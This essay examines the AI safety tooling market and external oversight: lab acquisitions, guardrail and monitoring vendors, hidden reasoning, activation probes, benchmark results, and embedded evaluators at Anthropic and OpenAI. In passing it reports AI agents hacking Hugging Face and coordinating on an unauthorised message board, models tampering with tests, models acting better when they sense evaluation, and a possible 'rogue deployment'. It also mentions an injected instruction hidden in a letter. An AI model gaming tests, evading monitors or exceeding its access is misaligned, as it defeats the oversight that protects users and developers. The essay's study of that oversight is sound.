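In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, The Information reported. Meta received a 49% stake without voting rights, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Google had reportedly planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year and soon moved to end the relationship. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, though it said it had begun winding the work down months earlier. In July Scale cut about 14% of its staff. Its new chief executive partly blamed overexpansion, so losing customers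 probably wasn't the only cause.

Scale insisted that it would protect customers' data and that Meta would get no special access, but its customers had little reason to risk relying on that promise. The tasks a lab sends to a data supplier can reveal what its next model is for and where the current one is weak, and other suppliers, such as Surge AI and Mercor, were eager for the business. Meta's investment drove away some of Scale's most valuable customers, even though it bought only a minority stake with no voting rights.

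Anthropic bought Stainless in 2026. Stainless's software turns a description of an API into the code libraries that developers use to call it from languages such as Python. OpenAI and Anthropic had both relied on the software before the purchase.

OpenAI could keep using the libraries it already had, because it publishes them under an open licence in its own name. But each new feature needs changes to the libraries in several programming languages, and a lab that ordered those changes from Stainless would have to describe the feature to a company that Anthropic now owns, perhaps before launch. A rival's practical options are to build its own generator or find another supplier. That is inconvenient but affordable for OpenAI, but it could be a serious expense for a small company that had built its developer tools around Stainless.

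Neither company's main product was a safety tool, but many safety companies also handle information that labs want to keep from one another. An outside monitor may see a lab's unreleased models, the attacks that work against them, and their unfixed faults. If one lab bought that monitor, the others would have at least as much reason to leave as Google had to leave Scale.

### Why Goodfire may be worth more unsold

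Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, makes tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. By comparison, Promptfoo was reportedly valued at $86 million in July 2025.

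OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a partnership as well as a purchase, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI seems to have wanted Goodfire's expertise. Goodfire's executives reportedly saw more value in selling to several labs.

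A simple example shows why they might be right. Suppose an interpretability company earns a profit of 10 from each of four labs. If one lab buys it and the other three leave, as Scale's customers did, the buyer loses 30 of the company's 40 in profit. The purchase makes sense only if sole control of the company is worth more than 30 to the buyer, for example because the company's researchers would give it a large lead in making reliable models.

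OpenAI faced a much smaller loss of income from rivals when it bought Promptfoo, because most of Promptfoo's revenue came from companies that use AI, not from labs. Teams at Anthropic and Google could use the open-source version for free, and they still can.

Goodfire sells to several labs but still depends on them, because its most valuable work needs access to the inside of a model, which a lab can refuse. In November 2026 it became one of four organisations to start assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A company that stays independent can still lose the people who make it valuable. Anthropic hired most of Humanloop's staff without buying its software, and a lab that can't agree a price with Goodfire could try to hire its researchers individually.

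## Can guardrail and monitoring vendors compete with a lab's own tools?

Unlike Goodfire, most guardrail and monitoring vendors can't see inside a lab's model. That access hardly matters for a filter that removes bank details, but it matters more when the insurer from the earlier example wants to know why its agent tried to pay an unapproved claim.

### What an outside tool can observe

The table covers closed models, which deployers can use only through an API. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a request. Weights are the numbers learned during training, and they stay the same across requests.

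| Layer | What an outside tool sees | Who controls access | What the lab's own tool can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | All the text the deployer sends and receives | Deployer | Patterns across many customers |
| Tool calls and logs | Actions on the deployer's systems | Deployer | Records of tools that run on the lab's servers |
| Reasoning | A summary or nothing | Lab | The full text |
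| Activations | Nothing | Lab | Signals from inside the model as it works |
| Weights | Nothing | Lab | The ability to study or change the model itself |

The insurer can send copies of every prompt, answer and database lookup to any vendor, so tools that use only the top two layers can work with every lab's models. These tools can also block an action before it happens, whatever caused the model to attempt it.

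Anthropic has narrowed customers' access to its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned only a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Claude 5 and later models return a summary only on request, and no setting returns the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports opening the logs of Anthropic's coding agent to read its reasoning and finding only an encrypted string of 600 characters.

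OpenAI doesn't return reasoning text either. Its customers can request a summary, though they may have to verify their organisation first, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Google returns only the final answer by default but offers optional summaries, according to its *Gemini thinking*. Buying through a cloud company doesn't avoid these limits, since Claude's full reasoning is also encrypted on Amazon's service.

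Summaries of a model's reasoning are a weak basis for a monitoring product. A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries, and if one leaves out that the agent noticed a hidden line in the garage's letter and decided to obey it, the insurer's monitor can't detect this. Summaries also go missing. In March 2026 one of OpenAI's summary settings began returning nothing on several models, according to the developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI acknowledged that its o3 model sometimes left out summaries, particularly on requests that gave it tools, which are the requests a monitor of agents most needs to understand.

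In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI cites safety as a reason for hiding this text. Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs or reasoning without permission. A model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation can also interfere with guardrails. Its API returns reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next request so the model can continue. On its newest models, the API now returns an error if anyone has changed the earlier conversation, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Suppose the insurer's guardrail finds the hidden instruction at the agent's fifth step and deletes it. The next request will fail unless the insurer agrees to drop the affected reasoning, which can make the model take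 longer and cost more. Anthropic has published alternatives for common edits, such as summarising old messages, so it has treated developers better than Apple treated makers of parental-control apps. But none of these alternatives is an obvious substitute for removing one malicious line.

### Inside the model

A lab can build a guardrail from activations the model has already computed. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The probe takes almost no extra computation.

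*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses probes to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. An earlier version of Anthropic's system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The new version flagged 0.05% in a trial that ran alongside the live service, and its computing costs were a fortieth of those of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Google has studied similar arrangements for its own models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

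Probes work best alongside a separate classifier because the two catch different things. *PGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail built into a model, which added 1.9% to 3.6% to the cost of running it. Having a separate model review the flagged responses raised the average score from 95.16 to 96.72. On one set of ordinary requests, it also cut the share of responses blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. Outside vendors could supply the separate model, but labs can also build their own, as Anthropic does with small versions of Claude.

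Outsiders can do the same work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A deployer can record such a model's activations, read its reasoning in full and keep using the same version indefinitely. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, produces raw reasoning that the company's hosted models don't show, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Probes need little computing power. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested them on twelve open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using one graphics processor per run and 10 to 200 labelled pairs of examples for each subject. But a probe fits only the model it was trained on. For example, the smallest Llama model in the study has 2,048 activations at each layer, and the largest has 8,192. A vendor must therefore train and test a new probe for every model, and it still can't offer one to customers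 who use Claude or GPT-6, because it can't access those models' activations.

### How the guardrails compare

Independent researchers can't include Anthropic's built-in classifiers when they compare guardrails, because Anthropic runs them only around its own models. But researchers can compare outside products with the tools that labs release separately. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and Britain's AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant.

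The table shows some of the researchers' results on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They asked GPT-5.2, a general model, to judge each prompt. The other systems are specialised filters.

| Guardrail | Supplier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Alibaba, open | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
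| Lakera Guard, default settings | Check Point | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI, open | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | $0.08 |
| Moderation API | OpenAI | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, open | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google, open | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

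Free tools from American labs ranged from good to nearly useless, so some of them pose little threat to vendors. The bigger problem for vendors of general content filters is that the best one in the test is free to download. At 10,000 messages a day, the insurer would spend about $1.30 a day on computing to run Qwen3Guard. False alarms would cost far more. At Lakera's rate in this test, about 2,000 of every 10,000 honest customers would have their messages flagged, although the insurer could probably reduce that by adjusting the settings.

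Specialised tools caught more prompt injections than general models did. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of injection attempts and flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. PIGuard, a small open model, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. The best general model caught 69.2%, though the researchers had asked the general models to look for harmful content, not injections. General models were more useful against jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts written in the same style. Lakera Guard caught slightly more but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

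Delays add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose the insurer's agent takes 20 steps and a guardrail checks the text before and after each one. Qwen3Guard would add about six seconds in total. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning before each verdict could add nearly seven minutes, since *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured one that took about 10 seconds each time. A simpler filter in the same study took 68 milliseconds and judged responses more accurately.

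Some published comparisons come from vendors. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI runs an index in which its own products lead most categories. Consultancies have also run tests for companies choosing a tool. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, reports that Cisco AI Defense did best on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts, with an F1 score of 0.845. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Sendín advises companies to test guardrails in the languages they will use. Vendors with good local knowledge could use it to sell to those companies.

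A test can favour one company without anyone intending it. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small model from the French lab Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and they suspected that the two models shared stylistic patterns. When they had a different model reword those prompts, the score fell to 94%. A lab-owned testing tool could favour that lab's guardrails in the same way if it used the lab's models to write its attacks. This matters for supplier comparisons such as Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, which covers products from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Lakera and used Promptfoo for its automated attacks.

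### Changes a vendor can't refuse

Many guardrail and monitoring products use a lab's model to judge difficult cases. The vendor pays the lab's prices and must stay within the lab's limits on how many requests an account can send. It also pays for reasoning that the model generates but the lab doesn't return.

Upgrading the judge model can make a vendor's product miss more attacks. In the jailbreak test, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of attacks, down from 90.5% for GPT-5.2, though false alarms also fell, from 15.9% to 12.5%. A vendor can avoid unexpected changes by using a fixed version of a model, but only until the lab retires it. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for the chat version of GPT-5.2, about eight months after the model's release.

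Vendors could depend less on labs by training their own small classifiers, and the quickest way is to have a strong model label the training examples. But labs' terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Because OpenAI, Google and Meta publish safety classifiers, a guardrail company may need legal advice on whether its own classifier competes with theirs.

The most serious risk is losing access altogether. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, as saying the company had less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's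 *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

Windsurf replied that it had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to The American Bazaar. It could still get some access to Claude through other companies, but not enough to meet demand. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the purchase, so as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply its main competitor, but Windsurf, which depended on Claude, lost most of its supply because of a sale that OpenAI never completed.

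A guardrail that only checks the insurer's traffic is less exposed to a cutoff than Windsurf was. The insurer has its own account with Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't cut off the guardrail without also cutting off the insurer. A vendor that runs Claude in its product under its own account is as exposed as Windsurf was. It can reduce the risk by keeping a second lab's model ready as a judge, but it will have to test both models after every update.

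### Who wants a separate tool?

Cross-model tools appeal most to deployers who use models from several labs. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37% of their companies used at least five models. This suggests that a sizeable group of large customers would find a single lab's tool too narrow, though some of those models may have come from the same lab. Small companies are less likely to use several suppliers.

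Investors expect demand to grow. Neo Security raised $100 million in July 2026 to build controls for companies' AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer*, 2026). In October, Harmonic Security, which governs how employees use AI tools, raised $50 million (Riley, 2026), and Rein Security raised $25 million (Wheatley, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, 2026). Pretxt, which supervises agents as they work, raised $5 million in November (Wheatley, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, 2026). This funding reflects investors' hopes rather than sales, and it will have to cover several years of competition with free products.

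The field is already crowded. In November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents, of which 42 were open source and 28 had been acquired or belonged to a parent company. The largest group, 23 tools, monitors agents across a company and enforces rules on them. Resellers are starting to choose between the vendors. Presidio, a large American reseller, said it increasingly tries to separate start-ups with lasting uses from those that offer a narrow feature (Alspach, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*).

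Regulation creates more demand for records than for independent tools. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them and keep automatic logs for at least six months. The insurer's motor claims assistant probably wouldn't be covered, but a system that set health insurance prices would be. The monitoring and logging rules don't require a company to buy its tools from someone other than the lab, so a dashboard from OpenAI or a log from Amazon could be enough.

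Insurers have more reason to care who made the tool, because they pay when it fails. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business that wants to avoid such an exclusion may have to show how it controls its models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance to audits of AI agents against its own standard. If more insurers did this, vendors could sell evidence for the audits as well as software. But an insurer might accept a lab's own tool if customers who used it made fewer claims.

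### If the lab's version is free

General content filters are the most exposed of these products to competition. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a small classifier with a larger guardrail that reasons step by step, both trained on the same data, and finds that the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Good filters are therefore cheap to make and run, so a vendor can't charge much for one. Guardrail companies can still earn money by adapting free classifiers, keeping false alarms low, and controlling what agents may do. For example, an insurer might limit automatic payments to £500. A lab won't know about that rule unless the insurer tells it, and a vendor can enforce the rule without access to the model's reasoning.

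Testing software has competed with free tools such as Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak from the start, so another free one from a lab would change little. Testing vendors make money from managed services, expert attackers and reports that customers can show to auditors. Independence also matters more for testing than for filtering, because customers use test results to choose between labs. Testing an application also requires only ordinary access to a model. The vendors' main weakness is that they need labs to tolerate large numbers of harmful requests, which would normally get an account suspended.

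Monitoring is harder for a lab to replace with a free product. A monitor that combines records from several labs' models with the customer's own databases has much the same protection that Datadog had against Amazon. Vendors that monitor what agents do should therefore be able to compete, especially for large customers.

Outside vendors are much less likely to compete at detecting what a model intends to do. If an insurer's agent is about to approve a false claim, an outside monitor can see the payment request and stop it. The lab might have noticed the problem several steps earlier from the model's reasoning or activations, and might also notice an agent that was behaving well only because it suspected a test. An outside vendor can offer such warnings for open models, but for closed ones the insurer has to rely on the lab to look for these signs and report them.

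## Can outside evaluators stay independent of the labs that let them in?

Outside monitoring vendors can't look inside closed models for early signs of trouble, and until recently most outside evaluators couldn't either. They usually tested a model shortly before its release, in nearly the same form that customers would get. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to internal models, data or staff. These evaluators can see far more than earlier ones could, but the lab still chooses them, decides what they see and has a say in what they publish.

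### What a finished model doesn't reveal

A lab trains a model in stages and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a model learns to pass programming tests by tampering with them, and the lab starts to penalise tampering. The model may then stop cheating, or keep cheating in ways the grader misses. The finished model could pass an evaluator's tests in either case, but the checkpoints and the records of its earlier attempts might show which happened.

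Apollo Research found that the kind of reinforcement learning labs use on their commercial models makes them more inclined to seek reward, so a model that behaves better after training may only have learned what its grader rewards. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo tested a training method that made models significantly less likely to pursue the wrong goals covertly, but didn't eliminate the behaviour. The models also got better at recognising tests of their alignment, and some of the improvement may have come from their behaving better when they recognised a test.

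Testing the final version misses other risks too, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could use that time to interfere with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. An evaluator can't learn about these by testing the model.

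METR faced this problem when it assessed AI agents inside four labs in early 2026. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Testing a model can show whether it has the means and give some idea of its motives. Opportunity depends on each lab's safeguards, so METR also drew on information from the companies and on an exercise in which testers looked for weaknesses from inside a lab.

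Evaluators also need inside access to investigate incidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They wanted to understand how the agents had come to use an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's account. Nobody could have reconstructed those events by prompting a public model.

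Some experiments are too demanding for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with it. Few organisations outside the major labs could have run the same experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead. The assessors recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. A review like this can catch bad methods, but the reviewers still depend on the lab to run the experiment and report the results honestly.

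### What assessors signed in 2025

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how restrictive outside testing could be before labs began embedding evaluators. One excerpt required OpenAI's written approval before publication and made the contract's terms confidential. An assessor bound by that confidentiality clause couldn't freely tell readers which restrictions it had accepted, so readers would have had trouble judging what its report might have left out.

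The restrictions loosened with time. A model counted as non-public only if OpenAI hadn't released it by the assessor's planned publication date, so an assessor could gain some freedom by delaying publication until after release. In another excerpt, confidentiality lapsed after two years for everything except trade secrets. But a warning is most useful before a model's release. OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract, so some assessors may have had better terms than others.

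A lab has good reasons to read a report before it is published, since an evaluator may misread a log or reveal how to get around a safeguard. But the lab could handle both problems without a veto, by sending corrections and asking for specific cuts. A veto also affects reports that the lab never blocks, because an evaluator who needs approval may soften a criticism before submitting it.

### Promises of employee-like access

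Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment in September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, NPR reported. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge, as Anthropic describes it, is much looser than Altman's, because a lab can work with an evaluator while showing it very little.

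On 22 September OpenAI published a document on what it wanted outside assessors to do. Much of it concerns safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or letting its staff use it. It consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether its teams followed the conditions they had set themselves, and whether its training methods reward deception.

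This gives assessors something specific to examine, which is better than trying out a model and reporting impressions. It also means they start from the lab's account of its own risks. OpenAI said the access should let assessors identify risks it had missed, but an assessor with a few weeks and a list of claims to check may not have time to look for other risks. The document also gave labs time to fix problems before assessors published them, and allowed labs to request redactions.

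Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto what METR published, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026). It compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily access, but bank inspectors work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

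The usefulness of access also depends on the evaluators. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Embedded evaluators' tests are hard to repeat because another organisation would have to get into the same building to check them.

### Five arrangements compared

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements from OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

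| Evaluator and lab | What it assesses | Access | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Six staff, started by mid-October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Six staff for four months |
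| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run | One run first, with a second assessment provisionally agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, and transcripts | Six weeks from early December |
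| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's platform | Continuing collaboration |

Apollo's assignment is the broadest of the four at OpenAI. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether demanding tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo can't answer the first or third question by testing only the finished model. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on the rest, and will list the questions it couldn't assess.

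METR has a narrower assignment, but it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments on the chosen training run. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though METR's findings won't show whether smaller runs went wrong in other ways.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than its models. This could be valuable, because a weakness in those tests would undermine many of the safety claims that depend on them. But OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce may review. A good result would therefore be little evidence that the other tests are sound, though if Transluce finds faults in the ones it reviews, the others are probably no better.

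Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and is glad OpenAI is getting the help. That seems right. A lab that understands its models better is probably safer, but a regulator won't be able to use Goodfire's findings to decide whether to trust the lab, as it could with an independent verdict.

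### Who can publish what

The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ in what the lab can remove from a report and what the evaluator can say about it.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab may have redacted | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
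| What the evaluator may say about redactions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Whether it considers them justified |
| Other rules on publishing | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what employees said | No results on internal-only models | No veto for Anthropic |
| Who gets the findings | The public | The public, with a full version for a board committee | The public |

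Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which removes much of what the public could gain from embedding. Its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they find that it deceives its users, Transluce can tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. But it can't publish the finding in its report, even though one of the main arguments for embedding is that models can be dangerous before their release.

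The committee also hears disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or a redaction, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee. It may also go directly to the committee, which it describes as independent. Committee members can overrule a manager who wants to hide something embarrassing, and few evaluators had such a route in 2025. But everyone who hears the dispute is at OpenAI or its foundation, and there is no outside arbitrator.

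OpenAI must also approve the employees Transluce sends, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs some check like this before it gives outsiders access to its models. But a lab could claim that a persistent critic has a conflict of interest, and the evaluator might quietly propose someone else.

### Talking to employees

An evaluator who can read a lab's records still has to know which ones to ask for. Employees can say which monitor keeps failing or which result surprised the team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading, only two of the four organisations at OpenAI seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

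Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds the evidence itself, perhaps in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and formal confirmation is stronger evidence than one engineer's memory. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and the company may be able to guess who said it.

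Employees have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. Labs must be able to act against leaks, and an evaluator's presence doesn't entitle every employee to hand over any document. But whatever the merits of that case, an engineer who is unsure what they may share will probably say less. Clear written protection for employees who answer an evaluator's questions would help more than a general invitation to cooperate.

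Anthropic's announced terms are more open on this point. According to Sizov, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer can therefore raise a concern without first checking whether METR's staff are allowed to hear it.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest evidence of how redaction works in practice. The report, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. NPR reported that it led some people in the field to worry that leading labs were close to having AI build more powerful models on its own, and to call for new regulation. METR had given the public important information about Anthropic's internal work, with the lab's cooperation.

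METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found a way to do research much faster, a detailed public account could help its rivals do the same, which would increase the risk the report was supposed to assess.

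The redactions still left readers unable to judge some important evidence for themselves. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. Readers lose little by relying on an evaluator's interpretation of clear evidence, but other experts who saw ambiguous evidence might reach a different conclusion. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to remove.

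The terms also look broader than those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, in October, when it said it could require redactions only in narrow, preset categories. According to METR's report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The assessment may have had separate terms, or the categories may be wider in practice than they sounded. Either way, a lab's description of its redaction rights is a poor guide to how much it will remove.

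Redaction rights haven't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report about the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automated AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions so that readers could compare them. METR also states in its account of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

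These are good signs, and better than we would have expected from the 2025 contracts. But no lab had to give up much for either report. Evaluators will find it harder to stay independent when their findings could delay the release of a model worth billions of dollars, particularly if the most damaging evidence is also commercially sensitive.

### The labs' case for limits, and the critics' reply

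Labs have good reasons not to treat evaluators exactly like employees. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. METR now has staff or planned assessments inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has to trust it not to pass secrets to the other. This could happen even by accident, because an evaluator who knows that one lab's experiment failed can hardly forget it when advising another.

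Evaluators also change jobs, and rival labs are often the most eager to hire someone who knows how a lab trains its models. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict where evaluators can work for a time after finishing a job. A cooling-off period protects the lab, but a long one could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators, and few people have the necessary skills.

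OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A short pilot with narrow questions is a reasonable way to find out what goes wrong before giving outsiders wider access.

The critics mostly accept that the pilots are useful but complain that OpenAI promised more. Transluce itself says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

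The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would struggle to do most jobs. Whether the limits also prevent firm conclusions depends on the question. Transluce can probably show that a particular test misses a particular kind of deception, because one good counterexample is enough. Apollo will find it much harder to show that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because it would have to know that it had seen all the relevant records. Narrow access therefore most weakens the reassuring conclusions that a lab would most like to publish.

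### How far disclosure helps

An evaluator that can't avoid restrictions can at least tell readers about them. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency", and regards OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the pilot. This reverses the 2025 contract clause that kept an agreement's terms confidential, and it doesn't require the lab to reveal trade secrets.

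Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. A shared standard makes disclosures easier to compare. Without one, a reader may not notice that one evaluator could interview employees and another couldn't.

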